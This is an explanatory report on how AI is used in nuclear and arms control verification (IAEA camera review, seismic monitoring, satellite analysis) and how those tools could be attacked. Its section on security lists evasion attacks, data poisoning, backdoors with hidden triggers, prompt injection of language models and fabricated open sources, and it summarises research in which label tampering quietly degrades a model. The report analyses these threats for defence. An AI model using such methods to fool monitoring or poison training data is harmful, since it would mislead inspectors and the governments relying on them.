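# Security of AI Tools Used in Arms Control Verification and Nonproliferation Monitoring

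## What does AI do in arms control verification?

Arms control verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping an arms control or nonproliferation commitment. The evidence comes from satellites, surveillance cameras, seals on containers, radiation detectors, seismometers, official declarations, scientific papers and news reports. Inspectors and analysts increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort this material, mostly to pick out the small part that a person should look at. These tools can be attacked like any other software, and they have some weaknesses of their own. An attacker who corrupts the data, the software or the trained model could hide a violation from inspectors or make them suspect one that never happened.

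### How verification works

Inspections are the best-known part of verification, but not the only one. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, starts with what states do alone. Whether or not a treaty exists, governments constantly monitor each other through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. A treaty can add cooperation, such as declarations, notifications, displays of equipment and site visits. Officials then have to judge what the evidence means, which Patton and Podvig consider arguably the most important step. The same facts can lead to a public accusation or a quiet consultation, depending on the political situation. An AI tool's output is one more piece of evidence in this process, and a government that dislikes the result has a strong incentive to question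 how the tool produced it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, the main system for checking that civilian nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities to the agency. The agency may then place video cameras in spent fuel storage areas and put seals on reactor components to reveal tampering, according to a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Inspectors confirm the inventory, take samples, examine the operator's records and compare their findings with the declaration. They return regularly to check seals and collect recordings, though some equipment now sends its data to offices elsewhere. When a state breaks its obligations, the agency's Board of Governors reports the case.

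Inspectors are absent most of the time, so the agency relies on cameras and seals for continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nobody has moved or altered the monitored material between visits. If the record has a gap, inspectors may have to measure everything again.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 relies more heavily on sensors. Its International Monitoring System, planned at 337 facilities around the world, detects vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and samples the air for radioactive traces of a nuclear test. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, where software and analysts turn the signals into a list of events for member states. The treaty has not entered into force, so nobody can yet demand the on-site inspections it provides for.

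Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit declared sites and have overseen the destruction of declared stockpiles. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so states rely on voluntary declarations and their own intelligence.

### Why the volume of work draws agencies to AI

In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 191 states and collected nearly 1,000 samples. It maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. These figures come from a video shown at the agency's safeguards symposium in November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

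Not all of these numbers are rising. Inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, more than in 2025, according to the IAEA. In-field verifications stood slightly above 3,000 in 2024, according to the IAEA's report for that year. The number of cameras has risen slightly from just over 1,300 in 2021, a figure from *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology* (Wagman and Nicula-Golovei). The number of satellite images has grown much more. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, lists 556 images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023. The 2025 total is about five times the 2017 one.

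Cameras create a lot of material to review because they run around the clock. If 1,400 cameras each took one picture every five minutes, they would produce about 400,000 pictures a day, nearly all showing nothing of interest. In the early 2020s, the agency had a core of about 275 inspectors whom it regularly sent into the field. Parada and colleagues expect new types of reactor to give the agency more facilities, material and information to check.

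The other reason is money. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), a plan that tells governments where the agency most needs outside help, refers to a growing workload and strained budgets. It announces an initiative called "SGAi" to find and deploy uses of AI in safeguards. The initiative's first aim is efficiency, and it also covers rules for responsible use. AI and machine-learning tools for analysis are among the 17 capabilities for which the agency most wants outside support. Its regular budget pays for inspections, but new tools depend heavily on voluntary contributions.

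### From a camera frame to a finding

Many people and machines handle a surveillance image before it affects a conclusion. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes an IAEA system for Canadian-designed CANDU power plants. Operators at these plants move spent fuel in large casks from cooling ponds to dry storage, and footage of these transfers is especially burdensome for inspectors to review.

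Suppose a camera above the pond takes a frame as a cask comes into view. For data authentication, a modern safeguards camera adds a digital signature, which later lets the agency check that the frame came from that camera and that nobody changed it on the way. The frame then travels over a network to the agency or, at sites without remote transmission, stays in storage until an inspector collects it.

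At the agency, dedicated servers run the frame through a convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, trained to recognise casks and their movements. The result goes to a program called Next Generation Surveillance Review. According to *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, a paper by IAEA and European Commission staff, this program addresses the shortcomings of review software that inspectorates had used for more than two decades. The program flags the event and can fill in part of a report template. An inspector then works out what the flagged event shows and checks it against what the operator declared. The agency combines that finding with seal checks, samples, satellite images and other information to evaluate the state as a whole.

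The data pipeline is the whole path from the sensor through transmission, storage, labelling and the model to the analyst's finding. Before a new frame arrives, someone has to label earlier pictures as "cask" or "no cask" so that the model can learn the difference, and a labelling error affects every later frame.

In tests, Thomas and colleagues found the trained models far more accurate than the usual method, motion detection, which reacts to changes in the picture without recognising what caused them. Greater accuracy should reduce false alarms, where the system flags a violation or event that did not occur. Missed detections, where the system fails to flag a real one, are more serious for an inspectorate. Inspectors can dismiss a false alarm when they see it, but they may never look at a frame the model did not flag, because the model saves time by letting them skip those frames.

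### The main tools

Video review has gone furthest towards routine use. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, built a new video review tool with inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards authority. In May 2026 the centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* reported that the inspectors were putting the tool into use across the EU. In the publication's example, the tool cuts the number of events for focused manual review over six months by 98%, from 700 to 11. The tool counts as deployed, although the rollout was still under way.

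*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer et al., 2026) describes how inspectors train models to classify surveillance images. Facilities differ so much that a single model would be hard to build, so inspectors train a separate one for each camera and each area of interest. Each combines a large vision model, which already extracts general features from images, with a small yes-or-no classifier for the task at hand. To save labour, the software uses active learning, which selects the images whose labels would help most, and label propagation, which extends a label from one image to others like it. However, this also means that a handful of labels can affect how the tool classifies a great many frames.

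The Joint Research Centre says that the tool still spots everything that matters, and that each model goes through lengthy testing with inspectors. The 98% figure measures labour saved, so it is not evidence that the tool spots everything that matters. A tool that skipped a real diversion of nuclear material would score just as well.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, took a different approach to the same task. It trained an algorithm only on footage of normal activity, so that the algorithm flags anything that departs from the pattern. This method doesn't require examples of cheating, which are rare. Shoman (2024), in *AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL*, lists the algorithm as "transitioned" from Sandia to the IAEA. That does not show that the IAEA uses it routinely, so it is safer to class it as on trial.

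Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing another video tool. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that uses models trained on both pictures and text, which let a reviewer search surveillance images by typing a description. At a training exercise, the toolkit processed images overnight, and the team presented the results to participants on the last day. The participants liked it, but an exercise of this kind cannot establish how often the search would miss something in a real facility.

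Using AI to count items is mostly still a proposal. In *Autonomous Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Safeguards*, Haddal, Hayden and Frazar (2018) imagined an inspector arriving at a fuel fabrication plant and loading a year of slow-frame video onto a laptop. A neural network would recognise and count the fuel assemblies, and the inspector would compare the total with the operator's declaration instead of counting by hand. They expected testing to take five years or more. One obstacle is that few pictures of the relevant objects are public. In *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*, Sandia researchers try to overcome this by combining real and computer-generated pictures of uranium hexafluoride containers. A related Sandia prototype, Inspecta, is a digital assistant that helps inspectors check seals, partly by reading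 printed numbers through a camera.

The basic task with satellite images is change detection. An analyst or a program compares two pictures of the same site, taken at different times, and looks for a new building, fresh digging or a plume from a cooling tower that should be idle. Parada and colleagues write that the IAEA already uses machine learning to help with its large datasets, including satellite imagery. They also describe help with image processing as one of the more achievable near-term uses, which suggests that much of the work was still to be done in 2024. Labelled examples are scarce here too, because it takes an expert to interpret a given roof or pipe. AI seems to be in limited use for this task, with larger tools on trial. In its January 2026 plan, the IAEA was still asking for outside help to process radar images and other newer kinds of satellite data.

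Seismic monitoring used automatic processing long before the current wave of AI, because analysts could not read every signal from a global network by eye. Newer models detect the arrival of seismic waves and help to distinguish explosions from earthquakes and mining blasts. The test-ban organisation's data centre has tested one such model, NET-VISA, alongside its older software. NET-VISA works out which set of events would best explain the signals at all the stations together. Analysts still review the results, and the tool is best described as on trial or in a supporting role.

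Sensor readings inside nuclear plants have proved harder for AI to interpret. Laboratories have tried to train models to notice missing material using readings from instruments that operators already have. This could reduce the need for expensive chemical analysis, but all of the work is still research. According to Shoman's summary of this work at Sandia, when a model learns without examples of theft or diversion, measurement uncertainty limits how small a loss it can detect. Machine learning performed well for reactors that use fuel pebbles, but it "might not be necessary" there because the anomalies the researchers expected were so easy to see.

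At least the simpler forms of document sorting are in use. The IAEA's Open-Source Information System collects material from the web every day, and analysts review, tag and annotate it. Parada and colleagues describe prototypes that rank new documents by likely relevance and assign them to a stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, such as enrichment or reprocessing. By early 2025 AI was already helping to identify and prioritise open-source information, according to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), the summary of a workshop with outside experts. The agency is still exploring the newer idea of using language models to read public sources and draft answers from them.

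According to the same workshop summary, none of these AI tools can replace the agency's analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. A person therefore makes the final judgment, but a sorting tool exerts much of its influence earlier, when it determines which 11 of 700 events that person will examine closely.

### Monitoring after New START

Safeguards apply to civilian nuclear material, while the arsenals of the United States and Russia came under a separate 2010 treaty, New START. Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes in a review of nuclear risks that the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. Russia had already suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in all, and 1,550 deployed warheads. It also provided for data exchanges,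 notifications and up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Verification always included remote monitoring, and now has to rely mostly on it.

Three months before the treaty ran out, Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, proposed a way to make that easier. Morić is a physicist at Princeton University, and Korda studies nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists. Under their approach, called "cooperative technical means", each side would help the other's satellites observe it, whereas national technical means require only that the other side does not interfere.

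The two countries would first recommit to the New START limits, resume exchanging data and promise again not to interfere with satellites. Then they would add measures such as these:

- The inspecting side picks a missile silo and a time window, and the host opens the silo door while a satellite passes over.
- Bombers and mobile launchers carry painted codes large enough to read from space.
- The host uncovers the front section of a chosen missile so that a satellite can count the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads.
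- At storage sites, the host puts concrete blocks before bunker gates, or lays sand, chains or metal reflectors on access roads, so that any movement of warheads leaves a mark visible to radar.

AI would have two uses in this proposed treaty arrangement. At air bases, an algorithm would detect, classify and count bombers in radar images, which satellites can take at night and through cloud. Once the weather cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to read the codes on the aircraft. At storage sites, AI-supported software would compare successive radar passes for slight disturbances of the ground and alert remote inspectors to anything unusual. The IAEA already tracks changes in series of radar images to look for undeclared activity at nuclear facilities. For the air-base task, Morić and Korda show an algorithm picking out and classifying airplanes and helicopters in 2020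 satellite images of Dyagilevo, a Russian base. This demonstration covers only one base, and no one is known to have been trying to fool the software.

Their best evidence that remote monitoring can work is a US State Department judgement from January 2025, nearly two years after Russia's suspension. The department concluded "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. This supports their case where large violations are concerned. But the department could presumably draw on everything US intelligence collects, so its judgement is weak evidence of how well an algorithm would count aircraft in radar images.

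Morić and Korda acknowledge that satellites cannot tell whether a re-entry vehicle holds a nuclear warhead or is a decoy, so a count gives only an upper limit on the number of warheads. It is unknown whether commercial satellites can reliably show that an open silo contains a missile, and a host country might use an inflatable or a cover to mislead the observer. Satellites do not yet watch any site continuously, so the movement of a few warheads could go unseen. At first, the scheme would be less likely to catch a violation than inspectors on the ground. Morić and Korda expect confidence to grow as observers learn the normal pattern at each site, and argue that large-scale cheating would become steadily harder to hide.

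Apart from these limits, which concern satellites and decoys, an error by the algorithm would be harder to catch because the scheme removes inspectors from the airfield, where they could notice a wrong count. Other satellites and intelligence sources would still provide a check, unless the same fault affected them too.

### What security means here

Information security specialists usually divide their subject into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information. It matters a great deal to the host (the state or operator whose site is monitored) because a camera may record commercial or military secrets along with the nuclear fuel. Availability means that inspectors have data and tools when they need them. If a camera loses power for a week, the gap may break continuity of knowledge even if nobody intended harm.

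Integrity means that nobody has altered data, software or a model without authorization. It matters most for AI-assisted verification because tampering can produce a wrong finding while the camera and review program still appear to work normally.

Attackers could go after different points in the pipeline:

- Sensor spoofing gives a genuine sensor a false signal, so that it records something that did not happen.
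- Denial of data blinds a sensor or cuts its connection, so that the record has a hole in it.
- An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model misreads it, while the model itself stays untouched.
- Data poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
- Prompt injection places text in a document or web page that a language model then follows as an instruction.
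- Fabricated public material, such as a forged satellite image or a false news report, misleads the people and programs that collect open sources.

Safeguards researchers were worried about some of these risks as early as 2018, when Haddal and colleagues listed a security weakness for each of the three tools they had proposed. An adversary might manipulate the training data of the program that counts fuel assemblies. The program that looks for anomalies in a reprocessing plant might have either its training data or its live readings manipulated. The third tool, a team of inspection robots, depended on a cloud network that somebody might break into.

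## Who would attack verification, and what would they gain?

The weaknesses that Haddal and colleagues listed in 2018 are dangerous only when somebody has a reason to exploit them and access to the equipment, the data or the people. A host, a hostile outsider, an insider and a supplier could each have both, but their motives and access differ greatly.

### Who can reach what

The host has the best access to monitoring equipment. It owns the building where the camera hangs and often supplies the electricity and network connection. Its staff work there every day, while inspectors only visit, and it decides what happens in front of the lens. It may also examine the equipment before anyone switches it on. According to Space War's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA cameras for nuclear site*, Iran did this in December 2021 with cameras meant for a workshop in Karaj. Hosts have a legitimate reason for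 such checks, known as equipment certification, because they need assurance that a device is safe and won't reveal more secrets than agreed. But their engineers also learn from them how the device works.

In 2011 the IAEA was looking into reports from its inspectors that Iranian officials might have hacked their phones and laptops when the devices were left unattended during visits. One diplomat quoted in the Associated Press' *Diplomats* (2011) said that something had certainly happened in some cases, but that other cases were only suppositions.

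A host can also influence a model through its training data, without access to the model itself. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, points out that baseline information in arms control usually comes at least partly from the other side's disclosures, and that an algorithm trained on an adversary's data may be especially easy to fool. The surveillance models described earlier are trained on footage of the host's daily routine at the facility they will later monitor.

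A rival state or political group that wants an agreement to collapse is often called a spoiler. It usually cannot enter the site, so it has to work through the internet, stolen passwords or information an agency takes in from outside. Some equipment is out of its reach. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, showed reporters a camera like those in Iran and said "cyberattack is not possible" because the device is not connected to a network, according to the Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief shows off Iran-style nuke monitoring camera*. That is a good answer for a remote attack on an isolated camera, but it does not cover sites that send images over a network or the computers that later review the footage.

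A spoiler's easiest option may be to give the IAEA a misleading document. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) wrote that the IAEA had come to depend on information from third parties since the early 1990s, most but not all of it public. It warned that the agency's credibility would suffer badly if it did not vet this information rigorously.

An insider, such as an inspector, analyst or system administrator, already has a valid password. Depending on the job, this person might copy files, change labels or adjust the threshold at which a tool flags an event. In the clearest documented case, an internal engineering assessment of two cylinders found at Douma, the site of a suspected chemical attack in Syria, was leaked and appeared on an outside group's website in May 2019. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) held an inquiry, which led to its *Report of the Investigation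 into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). It held two unnamed people responsible for deliberate breaches, while Russian and Syrian supporters praised them as whistle-blowers. The OPCW stood by its findings on Douma.

Suppliers build the sensors, software and models, so they have access before the inspectorate does and again with every update. AI adds more suppliers. Euratom's review tool, for instance, builds its small classifiers on top of a large vision model. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers machine-learning systems more exposed than traditional software, partly because developers use so many open-source components.

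The best-known abuse of a supplier's position came from the monitoring side. In the 1990s, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which was responsible for disarming Iraq, relied on American technicians to run its remote cameras. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999) reported that US intelligence services had used the commission's teams as cover for three years without its knowledge. According to *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* in Arms Control Today, the technicians installed equipment in 1996 to relay camera images to Baghdad and hid antennas in it to pick up Iraqi military communications. CBS News, citing the same newspaper investigation, reported that the people who installed and maintained the system were intelligence operatives. Today, several of the AI tools on offer to the IAEA come from US national laboratories. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered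 with them, but a host state that distrusts them could cite the UNSCOM case.

### Hiding, fabricating and discrediting

The host is the main party that would want to hide a violation. It wants the camera, the model or the analyst to miss it, and everyone to keep trusting the result.

A rival can gain from fabricating evidence of a treaty violation. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that someone who corrupted disease-surveillance data could mask a real incident, raise a false alarm about an outbreak, or invent evidence that a competitor had broken the Biological Weapons Convention, though they do not describe an actual case. Forged evidence could be useful even if it were soon exposed, because an accusation can do damage before analysts finish checking it. A later section covers how fabricated public evidence reaches analysts.

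Discrediting a true finding is even easier, since the attacker may only have to make tampering sound plausible. Iran removed the IAEA's cameras from the Karaj workshop after an apparent sabotage attack there in June 2021. It later told the agency that it was investigating whether "terrorists" had used the cameras to launch the attack, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*. Grossi called the idea absurd. Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* reports that Iran still cited its investigation as a reason to keep inspectors out.

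The pattern recurred in 2025, when the IAEA published a critical assessment of Iran's past nuclear work. Iran International reported that Iran accused the agency of relying on "fabricated documents" from its adversaries. An Iranian outlet then published papers allegedly stolen from Israel and used them to accuse Grossi of cooperating with Israel. The Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom reported that the papers did not appear to contain concrete evidence (*Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, 2025).

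AI gives a state in this position more grounds for objecting. The state can cite published research in which small changes fool an image classifier, and ask why anyone should believe this one. *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning* (Kegelmeyer 2017), a Sandia paper, describes a technical way to pursue the same aim. In a "quality" attack, the adversary makes a useful tool look so poor in testing that the defender never deploys it. In a "confidence" attack, the adversary persuades the defender to rely on a tool that doesn't work, which is what a state hiding a violation would want.

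### What a clean result is worth

To see how much an attacker gains by hiding violations, suppose that 1% of cases involve a violation, and that the tool catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant cases.

Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are violations and 9,900 are compliant. The tool catches 90 of the violations and misses 10. It flags 495 compliant cases by mistake and clears the other 9,405. Of the 9,415 clean results, 10 are violations, so a clean result lowers the chance of a violation from 1% to about 0.11%.

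In general, if *p* is the prior chance of a violation, *d* the share of violations the tool catches and *f* the share of compliant cases it wrongly flags, then:

chance of a violation after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Now suppose that an attack lowers *d* and leaves everything else alone.

| Share of violations caught | Violations missed | All clean results | Chance of a violation after a clean result |
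|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (no attack) | 10 | 9,415 | 0.11% |
| 20% | 80 | 9,485 | 0.84% |
| 0% | 100 | 9,505 | 1.05% |

At 20% detection, an analyst who doesn't know about the attack still believes the chance of a violation after a clean result is 0.11%, when it is actually about eight times higher. At zero detection, the true chance is slightly above the original 1%, because the tool still flags 495 compliant cases by mistake but no longer flags any violations. A clean result then gives no reassurance to anyone who knows of the attack.

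These figures are invented for illustration, and no published test provides such figures for a deployed tool. The calculation treats the tool as the only check, but seals, samples and other evidence would lower the risk unless the attack also affected them. It also assumes that the attack goes unnoticed, that the 1% starting figure is right, and that every violator uses the attack. If only half of them did, and the attack hid all their violations from the tool, the tool would still catch 45% of all violations, and a clean result would leave a 0.58% chance of a violation.

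Analysts would also need to know the tool's real detection rate, which ordinary testing may not reveal. In one of Kegelmeyer's examples, tampering with 100 of 500 training labels cut a model's real accuracy to about 60%, while the standard check on the training data still indicated about 90%.

In the same example, an attacker could flood inspectors with false alarms. Without an attack, the tool flags 585 cases, and about 15% of them are real violations. If the attacker raised the false-flag rate from 5% to 50%, the tool would flag 5,040 cases, and fewer than 2% would be real violations. Inspectors might well stop using the tool, even though it would still catch 90 out of 100 violations.

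### Better monitoring as better spying

The remaining aim is to steal monitoring data, and fear of such theft can stop states from reaching an agreement. Vaynman, who developed the idea earlier with Andrew Coe, calls the underlying problem the transparency-security trade-off. Each side needs to see enough to catch the other cheating, but the information that proves compliance can also expose targets and weak points. For example, a state has to reveal where its bases are to show that they hold no banned weapons. If the exposure would harm the state more than the arms race the agreement is meant to prevent, it will refuse to sign, even if it intended to comply.

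New technology can ease or worsen this trade-off. When a satellite can photograph something without the other side's help, using the image to check a treaty creates no new exposure, because the satellite would have taken it anyway. Intrusive monitoring is harder and depends heavily on what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, the ability to limit what a device collects and to prove to the host that the limit holds. A mounted camera allows fairly good control, since both sides can agree on its resolution and line of sight. Control is weaker with a human inspector, because the host can confiscate the inspector's notes but cannot stop the inspector from looking around or check what the inspector remembers.

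Vaynman rates AI very low on demonstrable control. To reassure a host, the monitoring side would have to explain its algorithms, which it may regard as secret and which might reveal how advanced its other military systems are. It may not even understand a neural network's behaviour itself. Restricting the data doesn't fully solve the problem, because although a host once knew roughly what to cover up, it cannot know what a rival's software might infer by combining one harmless-looking image with thousands of other records. Vaynman concludes that AI makes agreements less likely overall, even though it helps states monitor each other from a distance.

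According to Vaynman, US and Soviet inspection teams routinely included an intelligence component, and each side quietly accepted this. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 test-ban talks, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspections promised assurance but also created opportunities for espionage. Partly because of this and other disputes, the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspecting. Daley, who is mainly concerned with agreements to limit AI itself, adds that better analytical software makes it easier both to detect violations and to infer information the inspected country wants to protect.

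The prediction about AI has been tested less. Vaynman wrote in 2021 about tools that monitoring regimes might adopt later. The video tools now reaching inspectors mostly review footage that hosts had already agreed to provide, so they have not yet forced many governments to decide whether to accept a new kind of intrusion.

Poor security makes the trade-off worse, because a host that trusts the inspectors still has to worry about who might break into their computers. An archive of labelled footage from many facilities is more valuable to an attacker than the memory card from one camera. Iran's government already makes a similar argument, claiming in September 2026 that confidentiality breaches at the IAEA had helped saboteurs attack safeguarded sites, according to *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), a report from the state news agency IRNA. This is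 an allegation by an interested party, but inspectorates have lost information before.

### Known intrusions

In November 2012 a previously unknown group calling itself Parastoo posted contact details for more than 100 experts who worked with the IAEA. The agency acknowledged the theft (Associated Press, *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked*, 2012). The details came from an old server that the agency had already shut down, and the group called on the experts to investigate Israel's nuclear programme (DW, *Hackers steal atomic contacts*, 2012). A Western diplomat did not believe that the thieves had obtained anything about the agency's confidential work, according to a news report reposted in Sonatype's *U.N. atom agency says stolen information on hacker site* (2012). The intruders gained publicity and a list of people who might be targeted later.

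The 2018 attempt on the OPCW used more serious methods, but it failed. On 13 April, Dutch military intelligence disrupted an operation by four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The officers had set up specialised equipment near the OPCW's offices in The Hague and were preparing to hack its networks, according to ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018). The equipment was in the boot of a car parked outside the hotel next door, with an antenna pointed at the OPCW building. The head of Dutch military intelligence said the attackers had not breached the organisation's security, as DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018) reported.

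According to Computer Weekly, British intelligence said the Russians had first tried spearphishing (sending deceptive messages to particular people) and failed. The OPCW (2018) said it had seen more cyber activity since the start of that year. Russia dismissed the accusations.

The officers' aim is less certain. The OPCW was then investigating the nerve-agent poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* reports that Dutch officials said it was unclear whether the operation was related to the case. Kerr's *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment* treats the operation as an example of how hacking can combine with mass disinformation to undermine efforts to establish who used a weapon. On that reading, stolen files would have been used to help discredit a finding.

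A later case may have mattered more to inspections than either of these. In a confidential report of May 2025, the IAEA told its members it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. According to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, Grossi said the matter dated back a few years, while Iran called the accusation slanderous. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) point out in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the documents included questions inspectors planned to ask on upcoming visits. A host that knows the questions in advance can prepare its answers and its sites. The agency did not explain how Iran had obtained the documents, so this could have been a hack, a leak or an ordinary theft.

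Institutions similar to verification bodies remain targets. The International Criminal Court, which also gathers evidence that governments dislike, announced a "sophisticated and targeted" cybersecurity incident in June 2025. It was the second of its type in recent years, according to the court's *ICC detects and contains new sophisticated cyber security incident* (2025).

All of these cases concern theft, attempted theft or disclosure. None is known to have involved altered monitoring data, and no attack on an AI verification tool in service has become public. The lack of reported attacks is only mildly reassuring because few such tools have been in service for long, inspectorates keep much of their work confidential, and a successful evasion would look like normal activity at the facility.

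### Would a host bother?

A sceptic can object that a host has much simpler ways to cheat, such as refusing access, lying, cleaning up a site before inspectors arrive, or doing the forbidden work somewhere with no cameras. This objection has a lot of historical support. Safeguards concentrated on declared sites and largely missed Iraq's clandestine programme, which came to light in 1991 (Allison and Herzog, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, 2025). After 1998 Iraq shut out UN inspectors, although the UN had installed a remote monitoring system with 30 cameras three years earlier (Nextgov, *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections*, 2000).

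Iran has used most of these methods, and it needed no skill with neural networks to do so. Albright and colleagues list false explanations, relocated equipment, refusals to cooperate and the exclusion of individual inspectors. At Lavisan-Shian, a former weapons-programme headquarters, Iran cleared the ground so thoroughly in 2003 and 2004 that inspectors could take no useful environmental samples.

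Crude methods have drawbacks, though. Inspectors eventually found man-made uranium particles at three other sites that Iran had also tried to clean up. A refusal to cooperate is visible from the first day. In June 2025 the IAEA Board of Governors (2025) found that Iran's failures to cooperate amounted to non-compliance. In February 2026, after the Israeli and US attacks of the previous year, Iran told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and the agency reported a loss of continuity of knowledge, according to Newsday. Later that year the agency called nearly a year without access to Iran's enriched uranium "a matter of proliferation concern", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Raises 'Proliferation' Fears Over Iran Sites*. A state can evidently keep refusing for a long time, but other governments know what they have lost and can plan for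 the worst.

Whether a host tampers with monitoring or refuses access depends on what it wants. Allison and Herzog distinguish between states that race openly for a bomb and those that pursue one secretly. A state racing openly gains little from a doctored camera feed. One working in secret may want the reputation, trade and protection from attack that come with a clean record, and refusing access would put these at risk. Tampering makes the most sense when such a state needs to use material or equipment at a monitored site and expects few other checks. It is also more attractive when monitoring relies on satellites, because the host cannot deny them access.

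To see how far this objection goes, suppose that half of all violations in the earlier calculation happen at sites the tool doesn't monitor. Even an uncorrupted tool would then detect only 45% of all violations, and a clean result would leave a 0.58% chance of a violation. An attack that cuts detection at the monitored sites to 20% would raise this chance to 0.95%. The attacker gains about half as much as in the original example, because a clean result was already weaker evidence of compliance. A sensible inspectorate would therefore spend some of its money on finding undeclared sites rather than all of it on protecting its models.

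But the objection applies only to hosts. A foreign rival that wants to invent a violation cannot refuse access to a site it doesn't own, and a thief who wants the footage has no reason to keep inspectors away.

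## How can sensors and the data they send be falsified or cut off?

An attacker can corrupt a monitoring record before any AI tool receives it. A host could alter the device, change what is in front of it, edit the data in transit to the agency, resend old data or cut the connection. None of these methods requires knowledge of the model that later processes the data. The main defences are seals and digital signatures, each of which protects only part of the path from sensor to agency. Inspectorates used both long before the current AI tools.

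### Tampering with a device

Tampering means changing a device's hardware, software or wiring so that it reports something false. Some radiation detectors, for example, produce a gamma-ray spectrum, a chart of how many gamma rays arrived at each energy. The spectrum indicates which radioactive material is present and roughly how much. If hidden code adds 10% to every count, a container with 10% of its material missing looks full. A model that analyzes this spectrum will give the wrong answer even if it works correctly. The damage is worse if someone tampered with the detector before engineers collected the training data, because the model then learns the false readings as normal.

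Inspectors rely on seals between visits because opening and reclosing one should leave a trace, though seals don't keep anybody out. The IAEA's traditional metal seal is a small cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Technicians photograph the random scratches inside the cap before use and compare them when the seal comes back, so a substitute would not match. Other seals send light through a loop of fibre-optic cable, and electronic versions record the time of any interruption. A tamper-indicating enclosure is a housing for a whole camera or detector that shows any cut or drill hole. Some designs also erase the secret keys inside when somebody opens the enclosure.

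A seal can't show tampering that happened before it was attached, and an enclosure protects only what is inside it. Idaho National Laboratory studied one gap in the IAEA's unattended systems, the cable between the detector and its electronics. The detector sends electrical pulses along this cable, and the electronics turn them into numbers. Equipment further along, including any device that signs the data, would treat a false signal on the cable as a real reading. The laboratory investigated whether the cable's ordinary electrical noise could reveal interference, and described tampering at this point as one of the IAEA's long-standing challenges.

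### Equipment that both sides have to trust

The inspector and the host both have to trust the same device, for different reasons. The host relies on equipment certification, while the inspector needs equipment authentication, the assurance that the device is genuine and works as agreed. Each process makes the other harder. To certify a device, the host's engineers want to take it apart, perhaps unobserved, which also gives them their best opportunity to tamper with it. To authenticate it afterwards, the inspector wants to examine everything stored in it, which might include secret details of a warhead it has just measured.

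*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, describes how New START handled equipment that inspectors brought themselves. Inspectors had to send the equipment, or copies of it, to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could partly disassemble it during an eight-hour examination with an inspector present, and it stayed in a host-controlled building between uses.

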